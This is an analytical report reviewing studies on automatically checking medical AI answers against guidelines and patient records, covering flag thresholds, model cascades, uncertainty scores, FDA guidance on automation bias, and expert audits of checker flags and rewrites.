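If people act on only half of the flags (r = 0.5) and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an answer rises from 2% to 3.8%. Fewer answers are worth flagging because some of the flags will be ignored.

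A threshold of 2% also requires probabilities that are accurate near zero, where they are difficult to test. If the true contradiction rate were 2%, even a sample of 500 claims would leave a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. Do Rosario and Atef found clear errors at the extremes when they tested the decision model Jev. Of the claims that Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were. On 10 of the 495 claims, it reported complete certainty and was wrong. Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which is coarse for a threshold of 0.02. Developers can recalibrate a checker on their own labelled claims, but they would need many.

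### What reviewers see when contradictions are rare

In an illustrative example, a checker examines 1,000 claims, 3% of which the source contradicts. It flags 67% of the contradicted claims and passes 89% of the rest. These two rates are close to those of Reader A, a decision model in GauntletScore, although that test counted all unsupported claims, not just contradicted ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
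|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Sound | 107 | 863 | 970 |
| Total | 127 | 873 | 1,000 |

Only 16% of the flags are right. False alarms affect a larger share of sound answers than of sound claims because each answer contains several claims. If a sound answer has seven claims, each with an independent 89% chance of not being flagged, the chance that it gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.89^7, or about 56%. A system that withheld every flagged answer would therefore withhold more than half of its sound ones.

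The checker is still worth using if misses are harmful enough. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 50. Without a checker, the 30 contradictions would do 1,500 units of harm. Flagging every claim would reduce that to 970, and using the checker, with its 107 false alarms and 10 misses, would reduce it to about 600. But if reviewers dismiss half of the correct flags, the harm rises to about 1,100 units, which erases more than half of the checker's improvement over having no checker.

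When five out of six flags are false, reviewers may well dismiss the correct ones too. At two minutes each, reading 127 flags also takes more than four hours, or nearly 13 minutes for each real contradiction found.

Developers could improve the checker in either direction, with different results:

| Checker | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 107 | 16% | 602 |
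| Passes 97% of sound claims | 20 | 29 | 41% | 524 |
| Catches 90% of contradictions | 27 | 107 | 20% | 257 |

Catching more contradictions reduces harm much more than passing more sound claims does, but only if reviewers read all the flags. They are more likely to do so if the checker passes more sound claims, because that leaves fewer flags to read. A clinic can also sort the flags by expected harm, which is the probability of a contradiction multiplied by the harm that missing it would cause. Doses and contraindications would then come before dates and background facts.

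Ten of the 873 passed claims (about 1.1%) are contradicted by their sources, and nothing distinguishes them from the sound ones. That rate is below the 2% threshold, so leaving passed claims unflagged is reasonable if a missed contradiction is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If it were more than about 87 times as bad, passed claims would need a second look too. Marking passed claims "verified" would be risky, because readers might stop checking them.

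### Sending doubtful claims to a stronger model

A second model can check some claims before a person does. In a *cascade*, a cheap checker judges every claim, and a more expensive one rejudges those on which the first has low confidence. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade with the 495 general claims on which they had compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra. The cascade kept Jev's verdict if the larger of Jev's two probabilities, for "supported" and "unsupported", reached a threshold, and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's verdict. They chose the threshold on part of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits. On average, the cascade sent 29.9% of the claims to GPT-6 Astra.

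| Arrangement | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Perfect routing | 82.9% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The cascade cost about a third as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, and their balanced accuracies were statistically indistinguishable. The saving came from sending fewer claims to GPT-6 Astra, not from using Jev's confidence to choose them. When the researchers sent 30.9% of the claims to GPT-6 Astra at random, the cost was $2.81 and the balanced accuracy was 73.4%, also indistinguishable from GPT-6 Astra's.

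Choosing claims by Jev's confidence may still have improved accuracy. At all six shares the researchers tried, it beat choosing claims at random by 0.65 to 2.51 percentage points, but the sample was too small to show that the advantage was real.

"Perfect routing" sends GPT-6 Astra exactly the claims that Jev gets wrong. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answers, but it shows how much a better signal could improve routing. Routing depends on how well Jev's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, and the AUROC for this was only 0.722, compared with 0.868 when Jev's probability was used to separate supported from unsupported claims. Both models were also wrong on 66 claims, about three times as many as if their errors had been independent.

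For a medical system, the most important column is unsupported claims approved, and the cascade did worse on it than GPT-6 Astra alone. If Jev confidently approves a false claim, the cascade never sends it to the stronger model. Similarly, sending only flagged claims to the stronger model in the example of 1,000 claims could remove many of the 107 false alarms but none of the ten misses. To reduce misses, a developer could send every claim about a dose or contraindication to the stronger model, regardless of the cheaper model's confidence.

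The study also shows why developers should test a threshold on new claims. When the researchers chose the threshold and measured accuracy on the same claims, the cascade seemed to reach 75.8% for $1.62, more accurate and cheaper than the result in the table.

A person could decide the uncertain claims instead. The next table shows the results when Jev decided only the claims it was most confident about. Both error figures cover only those claims.

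| Share of claims Jev decided | Approved claims that were supported | Unsupported claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

At the strictest setting, Jev made few dangerous mistakes, but almost two thirds of the claims would have gone to a reviewer. The researchers did not choose these thresholds on separate data, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

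### Estimating whether an unfaithful claim is true

A flag for lack of support leaves open whether the claim is true. A score can help to decide whether to keep such a claim, label it or remove it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed a method called FRANQ that combines a faithfulness check with two confidence scores:

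> P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + (1 − P(faithful)) × P(true if unfaithful)

For long answers, FRANQ computes the three parts as follows:

1. AlignScore, the early checker that MiniCheck outperformed, estimates the probability that the passages support the claim.
2. The answering model's token probabilities for the claim, with the passages in the prompt, give the score for a faithful claim. A model can repeat a passage accurately and still misapply it to the question.
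3. The same token probabilities without the passages give the score for an unfaithful claim, which presumably came from the model's memory.

The researchers use *isotonic regression* to convert the two confidence scores into probabilities that a claim is true. This method uses labelled examples to fit a curve that never falls as the score rises. In the main version, they fit one curve to faithful claims and another to unfaithful ones.

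Illustrative values for the propranolol answer show what the formula does:

| Claim | P(faithful) | True if faithful | True if unfaithful | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a non-selective beta-blocker. | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| It helps to prevent migraine. | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| People with mild asthma can take it safely. | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

FRANQ handles the migraine claim well. The passage doesn't mention migraine, but the claim keeps a high score because the model assigns it high confidence from memory. The asthma claim shows a serious weakness. FRANQ treats both contradicted and unaddressed claims as "unfaithful" and scores both from the model's memory, so a claim that contradicts the passage can score 0.80 if the model assigns it high confidence.

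A version for medicine could use all three verdicts and give contradicted claims a low probability of being true. Suppose 95% of supported claims, 5% of contradicted claims and 80% of claims the source doesn't address turn out to be true. If a checker gives the asthma claim probabilities of 0.03 for "supported", 0.91 for "contradicted" and 0.06 for "not addressed", the score would be 0.03 × 0.95 + 0.91 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.80, or about 0.12. The 5% allows for errors in the source, and it should be higher if the source is old or unreliable.

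Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ on general questions, with Wikipedia passages and small open models. To measure how well it found false claims, they used the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which is high when false claims rank above true ones. The table shows the results for long answers.

| Answering model | FRANQ, main version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.140 | 0.124 |
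| Falcon 3B | 0.173 | 0.162 |
| Llama 8B | 0.081 | 0.102 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.090 | 0.112 |

The main version of FRANQ led on only two of the four models. The paper states that some version of FRANQ was best in every setting, but on Llama 8B a simple token-entropy score had the highest PR-AUC. All the PR-AUC values are low, probably because few of the claims were false. On short answers, the main version led on all four models, by 0.002 to 0.022.

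The researchers also had GPT-4o add plausible errors, such as wrong dates and places, to half of the passages. FRANQ reached a PR-AUC of 0.813 on short answers, compared with 0.801 for the score from memory alone. They got this result by replacing semantic entropy with the memory score for faithful claims in short answers. That change suits passages known to contain errors, but a clinic wouldn't usually know in advance that its passages contain them.

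FRANQ added 1.7 seconds to answers that took 2.2 seconds to generate, and its calibration needed only about 120 to 300 labelled examples. Both FRANQ and the conflict-aware score of Han and colleagues need the answering model's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Systems that say "I don't know"

A system can also prompt the answering model to express uncertainty, so that fewer doubtful claims reach the checker. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) tested this with a system called CERTA, which measures the similarity between the embeddings of the question, the passage and the answer, then instructs the model on how certain to be. The researchers adapted 30 multiple-choice questions from the TrustLLM benchmark, each with "I don't know" as an option, and paired each question with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant passage. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-Small-3.1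 answered every question with each passage, giving 180 answers for each version of the system.

| Version | "I don't know" answers out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 106 |
| Prompt asks for honesty about certainty | 124 |
| Prompt adds the similarity of question and passage | 149 |
| Second attempt, using all three similarities | 142 |

Asking for honesty alone produced a good part of the increase, and the most complex version did no better than the simpler one before it. When the passages were incomplete, GPT-4.1 gave a definite answer to 19 of the 30 questions with ordinary RAG and to 6 with the third version.

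These results are hard to apply to medicine. Only six of the questions were factual, and the rest asked about preferences, opinions and morals, where "I don't know" is often the best answer. With relevant passages, GPT-4.1's definite answers fell from 22 to 12. If a model's definite answers fell that much on questions about drug doses, it could be withholding many correct answers.

CERTA's similarity scores also cannot detect contradictions. As with the searches described earlier, a claim and its negation look similar, so an answer that contradicts its source could get a high certainty score. The scores are better suited to detecting off-topic passages.

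CERTA's demonstration software lets the user choose what happens when certainty is low. The system can answer as usual, reply only "I don't know", or answer from the model's own knowledge. The last option is risky in medicine because it drops the source just when the model has trouble using it. Adding a reason to "I don't know" is more helpful, because a reader who learns that the passage covers migraine but not asthma can look for the right leaflet.

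Software can also abstain before it writes an answer if the search finds nothing trustworthy. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used labelled examples to set a search-score threshold that about 90% of correct passages should pass. Of the questions about PubMed research abstracts, 91.3% had at least one passage above the threshold. The figures were lower for two sets of financial questions, at 75.8% and 61.4%, because the search often failed to find the right document.

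Removing passages below the threshold barely changed the share of PubMed answers that a judge model rated consistent (78.6% with the filter, 77.9% without). On the two financial sets, the share fell by about 10 and 16 percentage points. A clinic should therefore test such a threshold on its own documents and search software.

### Whether people use the warnings

A warning helps only if readers heed it, which software tests cannot measure. Di Scala and colleagues did not test their display with users. They cite Sunnie Kim and colleagues, who found that hedged wording made people less likely to rely too much on an AI system. That is encouraging, but it may not hold for contradiction flags, because a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…" applies to the whole answer, while with a flag the reader has to compare two specific statements.

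People can also trust a checker too much. In the tests described earlier, seeing ContraCrow's reasoning may have made experts more willing to accept its flags. This is a reason to show reviewers the claim and the source sentence before the verdict.

US regulators call this kind of excessive trust *automation bias*. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), the main US guidance on software that advises clinicians, distinguishes two kinds of mistake: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Accepting a false flag is the first kind, and missing a contradiction because the checker passed the answer is the second.

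The guidance is not legally binding. It explains when software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the rules for devices. One of the four conditions is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. To meet it, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling should:

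- identify the sources, for example with a guideline's date or version
- explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the software
- show the relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing
- put the most important information first, to avoid overloading the reader

Showing the conflicting passage with its date would help meet this condition, but the other information is needed too. One example in the guidance closely resembles the propranolol case. Software that tells a clinician not to prescribe a non-selective beta-blocker to a patient with asthma can fall outside the definition of a device if it meets all four conditions.

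FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks fails the condition that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, because they are unlikely to have time. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that FDA used to consider urgency under a separate condition about the type of recommendation. Displaying a source passage is therefore a weak safeguard in an emergency, and the software may need to stop a dangerous recommendation automatically.

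Under the guidance, software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or carers meets the definition of a device, even if it shows its sources. Patients who read a sentence from a leaflet often can't tell whether it applies to them, so a service for patients has more reason to abstain or involve a pharmacist.

FDA is also considering how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, and published proposals for comment in August. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software approved, summarises them in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). According to its summary, the proposed tests would count false confidence about disputed or outdated information as a safety failure. They would also penalise software for refusing too often or for sending everyone to the emergency department. The proposals are not official guidance. If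 FDA adopts them, a developer could not make a medical system look safe just by having it abstain whenever a checker raises a flag.

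## How complete checking systems have performed on medical questions

Most of the tests described so far cover a single step, such as finding passages or judging claims. Two studies from late 2026 ran whole systems on medical questions, from the first answer to the rewritten one, and had medical experts judge the results. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, September 2026) mainly tested whether checking improved the answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examined every flag to measure how many were right. Checking improved more answers than it made worse, but the checkers missed about half or more of the errors, and rewriting sometimes turned correct statements into wrong ones.

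### Checking and rewriting answers about cancer and neurology

The system that Vladika and colleagues built uses GPT-4o for every step:

1. GPT-4o answers the question from passages of clinical guidelines.
2. It splits the answer into claims, typically about seven.
3. The system searches the guidelines again for each claim, and GPT-4o uses the seven closest passages to label the claim true or false.
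4. GPT-4o rewrites each false claim and checks the new version, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the whole answer to include the corrected claims.

GPT-4o can also check a claim against the question, so it doesn't reject a fact about the patient just because no guideline mentions it. Running a new search for each claim gave better results than reusing the passages used for the answer. The system has only two verdicts, so it does not separate claims the guidelines contradict from claims they don't address.

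The researchers tested the system on 215 questions. Forty came from real cases at a tumour board, a meeting where specialists from several fields decide how to treat a patient's cancer.

| Questions | Number | Sensitivity | Precision | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used for tuning) | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
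| Tumour-board cases | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

Across all four sets, the system improved about 41 answers and worsened about 9. On one set, adding four worked examples to each prompt raised sensitivity from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. The 78% is probably too high, because Vladika and colleagues chose their prompts using the same questions. On the other three sets, the system with these prompts missed about half of the false claims but raised few false alarms.

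The tumour-board answers had the most room for improvement. The system found something to correct in 80% of them, compared with 12% of the answers in the second set. The tumour-board questions required GPT-4o to apply the guidelines to a complicated patient, while most of the other questions had a direct answer in a guideline.

The evidence for that 50% improvement is weaker than for the other cancer test, though. One medically trained scientist, supervised by a senior colleague, rated the tumour-board answers, while four physicians rated the answers in the other test without seeing one another's verdicts. With only 40 tumour-board cases, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The figures also changed before publication. The May 2025 preprint reported 80 tumour-board cases, with 40% of answers improved and a precision of 97%, but the same total of 519 claims as the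 final version.

### Where the 80% detection rate comes from

The abstract reports "an 80% hallucination detection rate", but GPT-4o did much worse in the main results. It caught 50% of hallucinations in the tuning set, 38% in the second set, 25% in the tumour-board cases and none in neurology. The 80% comes from a separate comparison of seven models on the tuning questions, which the researchers used to develop the system. MedGemma 27B, a Google model with medical training, achieved that score, the highest of the seven.

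All these percentages depend on very few cases. Hallucinations made up about 2% of the 404 claims in the second set, so 38% probably means three out of eight. In neurology the rate rounds to zero, so at most two of the 474 claims were hallucinations.

The overall sensitivity covers more than hallucinations. The raters also marked claims as incorrect, incomplete or lacking context, and the system was apparently better at catching some of these. In the tumour-board cases, it caught 46% of all faulty claims but only about a quarter of the hallucinations and a similar share of the inaccuracies. A hospital that mainly wants to stop invented or wrong statements should therefore expect the system to catch a smaller share of them than the overall sensitivity.

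Vladika and colleagues also compared their system with *self-refine*, in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it without checking each claim against a source. GPT-4o scored both methods on AMEGA, a set of 135 questions with 1,337 marking criteria drawn from medical guidelines.

| Answering model | Score before | Gain from checking claims | Gain from self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
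| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 |

Checking claims was clearly better for the small Llama model, worse for GPT-4o and about equal for Gemini. The scores are a doubtful measure of quality, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below a model with 3 billion parameters. Vladika and colleagues think this may be because they had optimised the prompts for GPT models.

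Self-refine also cannot show readers where a statement comes from. When GPT-4o had to pick the guideline passage that best matched a claim, its first choice was right 75% of the time, and its top three choices included the right passage 92% of the time. Checking and rewriting together used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

### An audit of 606 flags in cardiology

Masimov and colleagues used 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. A hundred of the questions described patients based on published case reports. A practising internist approved all 160 questions.

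GPT-5.4 answered without retrieved passages so that errors would arise naturally. The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims, compared each claim with five guideline passages, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable, which correspond to the three verdicts used here. If any claims were refuted, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer to fix them and GPT-4.1-mini checked it again, for up to three rounds.

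The researchers tried four ways of finding the passages and ran each three times, which gave 1,920 checked answers. They then examined all 606 flags from the first round of checking.

| Finding | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9% |
| Checker error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 38.8% |
| Deviation between sources: another source supports the claim, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
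| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

Fewer than half of the flags were true hallucinations, so researchers who trusted the checker would have reported about twice as many errors as it had found. The 37 version mismatches are borderline. Masimov and colleagues don't count them as successes, but a contradiction check should flag a claim that follows an old guideline and conflicts with the current one. Including them raises the share of useful flags to 53%. The checker should have given the 50 deviations between sources the verdict "not addressed".

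The internist reviewed the claims that the audit had classed as hallucinations and confirmed that they were. The paper describes no such review for the 235 checker errors, so the true precision could differ somewhat.

Because the same claim could appear in several runs and set-ups, the 284 flags represent only 59 distinct errors. Most of the erroneous claims were close to what the guideline said. Twenty-five gave a wrong number, such as a threshold or dose, and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six attributed content to a part of the guideline that did not contain it.

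The way the system found its passages made a modest difference:

| Retrieval set-up | Flags | Precision | Known errors caught over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chunks | 141 | 44.7% | 42 of 59 |
| Small chunks | 154 | 46.8% | 42 of 59 |
| Small chunks, correct guideline only | 157 | 45.2% | 43 of 59 |
| Small chunks, correct section only | 154 | 50.6% | 47 of 59 |

The last set-up did best, but it had to be given the guideline section that each question came from. A live system would usually have to predict the section, and a wrong prediction could leave out the relevant passage.

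### Few errors caught, but few accepted claims wrong

In a single run, each set-up caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known errors. Yet when the internist, who could not see the checker's verdicts, reviewed 100 claims it had accepted, only five were wrong. Masimov and colleagues had deliberately included extra claims that a second model disputed. After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong.

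These results are compatible because recall is a share of all errors, while the miss rate of 3.2% is a share of accepted claims. Applying the 3.2% to all 14,274 accepted claims gives these approximate totals:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucinations or errors | 284 | 452 | 736 |
| Other claims | 322 | 13,822 | 14,144 |
| Total | 606 | 14,274 | 14,880 |

The checker caught 284 of 736 errors, or 39%. The 452 it missed were only 3.2% of the accepted claims because GPT-5.4 had made few errors. This miss rate would have been only about 5% even if the checker had accepted every claim, so a low miss rate can reflect the answering model's accuracy more than the checker's.

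The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five wrong claims. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, or from 95 to 963 missed errors, so the checker could have caught between 23% and 75% of all errors. The internist also sampled only claims labelled "supported". Claims labelled "unverifiable" are not rewritten either, and the study did not estimate how many of those were wrong.

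The study's most favourable result leaves out the missed errors. According to the abstract, the system "reduced genuine errors in final answers to 1.7%", but this figure (32 of 1,920 answers) includes only errors that the checker was still flagging when the rewriting stopped. At the central estimate, the checker had accepted another 452 errors, or about 24 for every 100 answers, so the true share of answers with an error was probably much higher than 1.7%.

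Masimov and colleagues overstate the benefit when they describe a reduction "by roughly an order of magnitude", because that figure leaves out the errors the checker missed. The final answers still contained 49 flagged errors and an estimated 452 missed ones, or about 500 in total, compared with 736 at the start. That is a reduction of roughly a third, but because the miss rate is uncertain, it could be anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths.

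### Results that change from run to run

With its three runs combined, each set-up caught 71% to 80% of the known errors, about twice as many as in a single run. Only about 12% of the errors that a set-up caught turned up in all three runs. Masimov and colleagues attribute this variation to randomness in the models and recommend running the system three times when missing an error would be serious. Each run cost less than two cents per answer.

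However, each run seems to have started with a newly written answer. If GPT-5.4 gave a wrong threshold in one run and the right one in the next, the second answer contained no such error, but the study would still count that run as a miss. The results therefore combine differences in what the model wrote with differences in what the checker detected. Running the checker three times on one fixed answer might add much less than the pooled figures suggest.

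The recall figures are also limited because the 59 known errors include only those that at least one run flagged. Any error that every run missed is left out of the total, so pooling all the runs and set-ups gives a recall of 100% by definition.

A flag was more likely to be right when the set-ups agreed. Within a run, all four set-ups checked the same answer. Of the claims that only one set-up ever flagged, 26% were true hallucinations, compared with 56% of the claims that all four flagged. Clinicians with limited time could start with the claims that all four flagged.

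As a second opinion, Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check all 606 flagged claims and 300 accepted ones against the same passages that GPT-4.1-mini had seen. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.505, usually considered moderate agreement. GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but it also repeated 113 of the 235 checker errors. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes when checking them.

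Disagreement was most informative for accepted claims. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of the 300 in the sample, and the internist found three of them wrong. Of 89 undisputed claims, two were wrong. The numbers are small, but having a person review the disputed claims would take little work and might catch some errors that the first checker missed.

### How rewriting adds errors

When a checker flags a correct claim, the rewriting model has to fix something that isn't broken. Masimov and colleagues traced what happened to each distinct claim:

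| Result of rewriting | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened until the checker accepted it | 8 | 17 |
| Became wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Varied between runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting corrected almost two thirds of the real errors, but it also turned a fifth of the wrongly flagged claims into errors. Rewriting had introduced 17 (35%) of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers. The audit found 44 flags in total where rewriting had done harm, so the checker probably missed some of the new errors.

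The rewriting stopped with no flags left in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the set-up. The checker can accept claims that are still wrong or that have become too vague to be useful, so these figures do not measure how many answers were correct.

Based on the two checkers' verdicts, if the system had rewritten a claim only when both flagged it, the share of true hallucinations among flagged claims would have risen from 47% to 61%. This rule would also have prevented about 20 of the 44 harmful rewrites, but it would have left 50 of the 284 true hallucinations in place.

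Vladika and colleagues found less harm when GPT-4o did the rewriting. Of the true claims that it wrongly flagged in the tumour-board cases, 17% became false, which probably means one claim out of six. None did in the other three sets. Other models did worse on the tuning questions:

| Model | True claims made false, as a share of those wrongly flagged | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
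| GPT-4o | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 44% | 30% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0% | 18% | 16% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 0% | 4% | 10% |

MedGemma caught the most errors and improved the most answers. It worsened almost half of the true claims it flagged, but it flagged few true claims, so this affected few answers. OpenBioLLM, which has medical training, worsened more answers than it improved, even though 88% of its flags were correct.

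Some models also fail to improve their answers when errors are correctly flagged. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) showed four models the errors that a judge model had found in their explanations and asked them to rewrite the explanations. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its factual contradictions by 53%, and Qwen3-32B by 19%. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B showed no measurable improvement. It removed most of the internal contradictions it was shown, but introduced new ones at about twice the rate of the other models. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers might do better to show the flagged errors to a clinician than to let the model rewrite its answers.

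### Why the two studies differ

The precision of the flags was 66% to 100% in the oncology and neurology study and only 45% to 51% in the cardiology study. Much of this difference could come from the methods:

| | Vladika and colleagues | Masimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | GPT-4o with guideline passages | GPT-5.4 from memory |
| Checker | GPT-4o, with four worked examples | GPT-4.1-mini, with instructions only |
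| Passages per claim | 7 | 5 |
| A flag counts as right if | Raters agree that the claim is faulty | The claim contradicts the guideline |
| Main strength | Experts compared whole answers before and after | People examined every flag |

The cardiology study used a stricter definition of a correct flag and a cheaper checker. Its questions also depended heavily on exact thresholds and grades of recommendation. The results therefore don't show that one system is better than the other, or that checking works worse in cardiology.

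The first study is the closer match for a system that answers from documents, because its answers came from retrieved passages. The second is more useful for estimating how much to trust an individual flag. Both relied heavily on one expert for important judgments.

In both studies, the researchers wrote or selected the questions, and neither study followed clinicians or patients who used the answers. It is therefore unknown whether checking leads to better treatment decisions or prevents harm. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations more when they could see each claim linked to a guideline. That added trust could be harmful if the checker misses half of the errors.

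Tests with planted errors can make checkers look much better. In a study reported by Targeted Oncology (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors that researchers had inserted into complex discharge summaries, while cancer specialists found an average of 47.8%. Inserted errors, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen, may be easier to notice than GPT-5.4's own near misses. The choice of model also matters, since Gemma 3 27B found only 35.6% of the same errors.

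### Checking hospital notes against patient records

A patient's record can serve as the source, like a guideline. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits a summary of a hospital stay into statements and searches the patient's earlier notes for up to 50 relevant facts. Llama 3.1 70B then labels each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". In one example, a summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The notes showed that the tube was for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported".

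To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling about 13,000 statements from summaries for 100 intensive-care patients. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the majority's label counted as correct. The table shows the results for summaries written by a language model.

| Unit checked | VeriFact's agreement with the majority label | Agreement between individual clinicians |
|---|---|---|
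| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The abstract compares the 92.7% for sentences with the 88.5% for single claims and suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports a similar comparison from the final journal article, 93.2% against 88.5%. But the two columns measure different things, and a majority label is easier to agree with because it contains fewer mistakes than one clinician's label.

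A clinician's accuracy can be estimated from how often two clinicians agree. If there are only two labels and clinicians make independent mistakes, two clinicians who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement of 88.5% on single claims then implies that each clinician is right about 94% of the time, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. For sentences, the same calculation gives about 92%, close to VeriFact's 92.7%. VeriFact may therefore be about as accurate as a clinician on sentences but less accurate on single claims.

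Most statements in these summaries were supported, so overall agreement is a poor measure of how well VeriFact finds errors. The clinicians also had trouble identifying errors. When at least one of them had chosen "not supported", they agreed with one another only 31% to 34% of the time. That label is broader than "contradicted" because it includes statements that the record supports only in part, according to the description of the data, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026).

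VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things that the available notes didn't contain. Even with "not supported" and "not addressed" merged into one label, agreement with clinicians fell to about 79%. VeriFact also used "not supported" too often where clinicians chose "not addressed", so a doctor who adds a new fact to a note or corrects a model's draft could get a warning that the record conflicts with the change.

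Like other claim checks, VeriFact cannot find omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a test for omissions in which clinicians list the most important facts about a hospital stay and several models vote on whether a summary contains each one. The models' votes agreed with the majority of seven physicians (kappa 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert). The method requires clinicians to write a list for every case, so it is better suited to testing a system than to checking each summary in daily use.

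### Chatbots that check their own answers

A patient who uses an ordinary chatbot may have no guideline or record to check its answer against, and may ask the chatbot whether the answer was right. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (April 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM-70B in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, without giving either model any source documents.

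In the main scenario, a 23-year-old woman taking isotretinoin for acne thinks she might be pregnant. Isotretinoin can seriously harm a fetus. GPT-4o wrote the advice, and both models then checked it. Their verdicts agreed with those of three pharmacists 86% of the time. GPT-4o took 42 seconds, and the pharmacists took 18 minutes on average.

This agreement is weak evidence that the models can detect errors. The pharmacists judged 13 of the 16 claims in the advice true and the other three mostly true, so there were no false claims to find. Both models labeled every claim true, so a program that always answered "true" would have done equally well.

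A second test used 20 short statements about drugs, half of them false. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 and OpenBioLLM on 19. This tests better whether the models can recognise false statements, but it is small. A checker that was right 90% of the time would still get all 20 right about one time in eight. Short statements such as "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness and drowsiness" are also easier to judge than advice whose meaning depends on the rest of the answer.

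The acne advice had that kind of problem. An early passage advised the woman to stop isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, while the conclusion advised her to stop immediately, which the pharmacists considered essential. Ryan and colleagues used a separate prompt to look for inconsistencies and contradictions, but it did not detect this one. GPT-4o instead suggested additions such as more sensitive pregnancy tests and mental health support. A check against a drug leaflet with an instruction to stop at once would at least have given the model a specific sentence to compare with the dangerous earlier advice.
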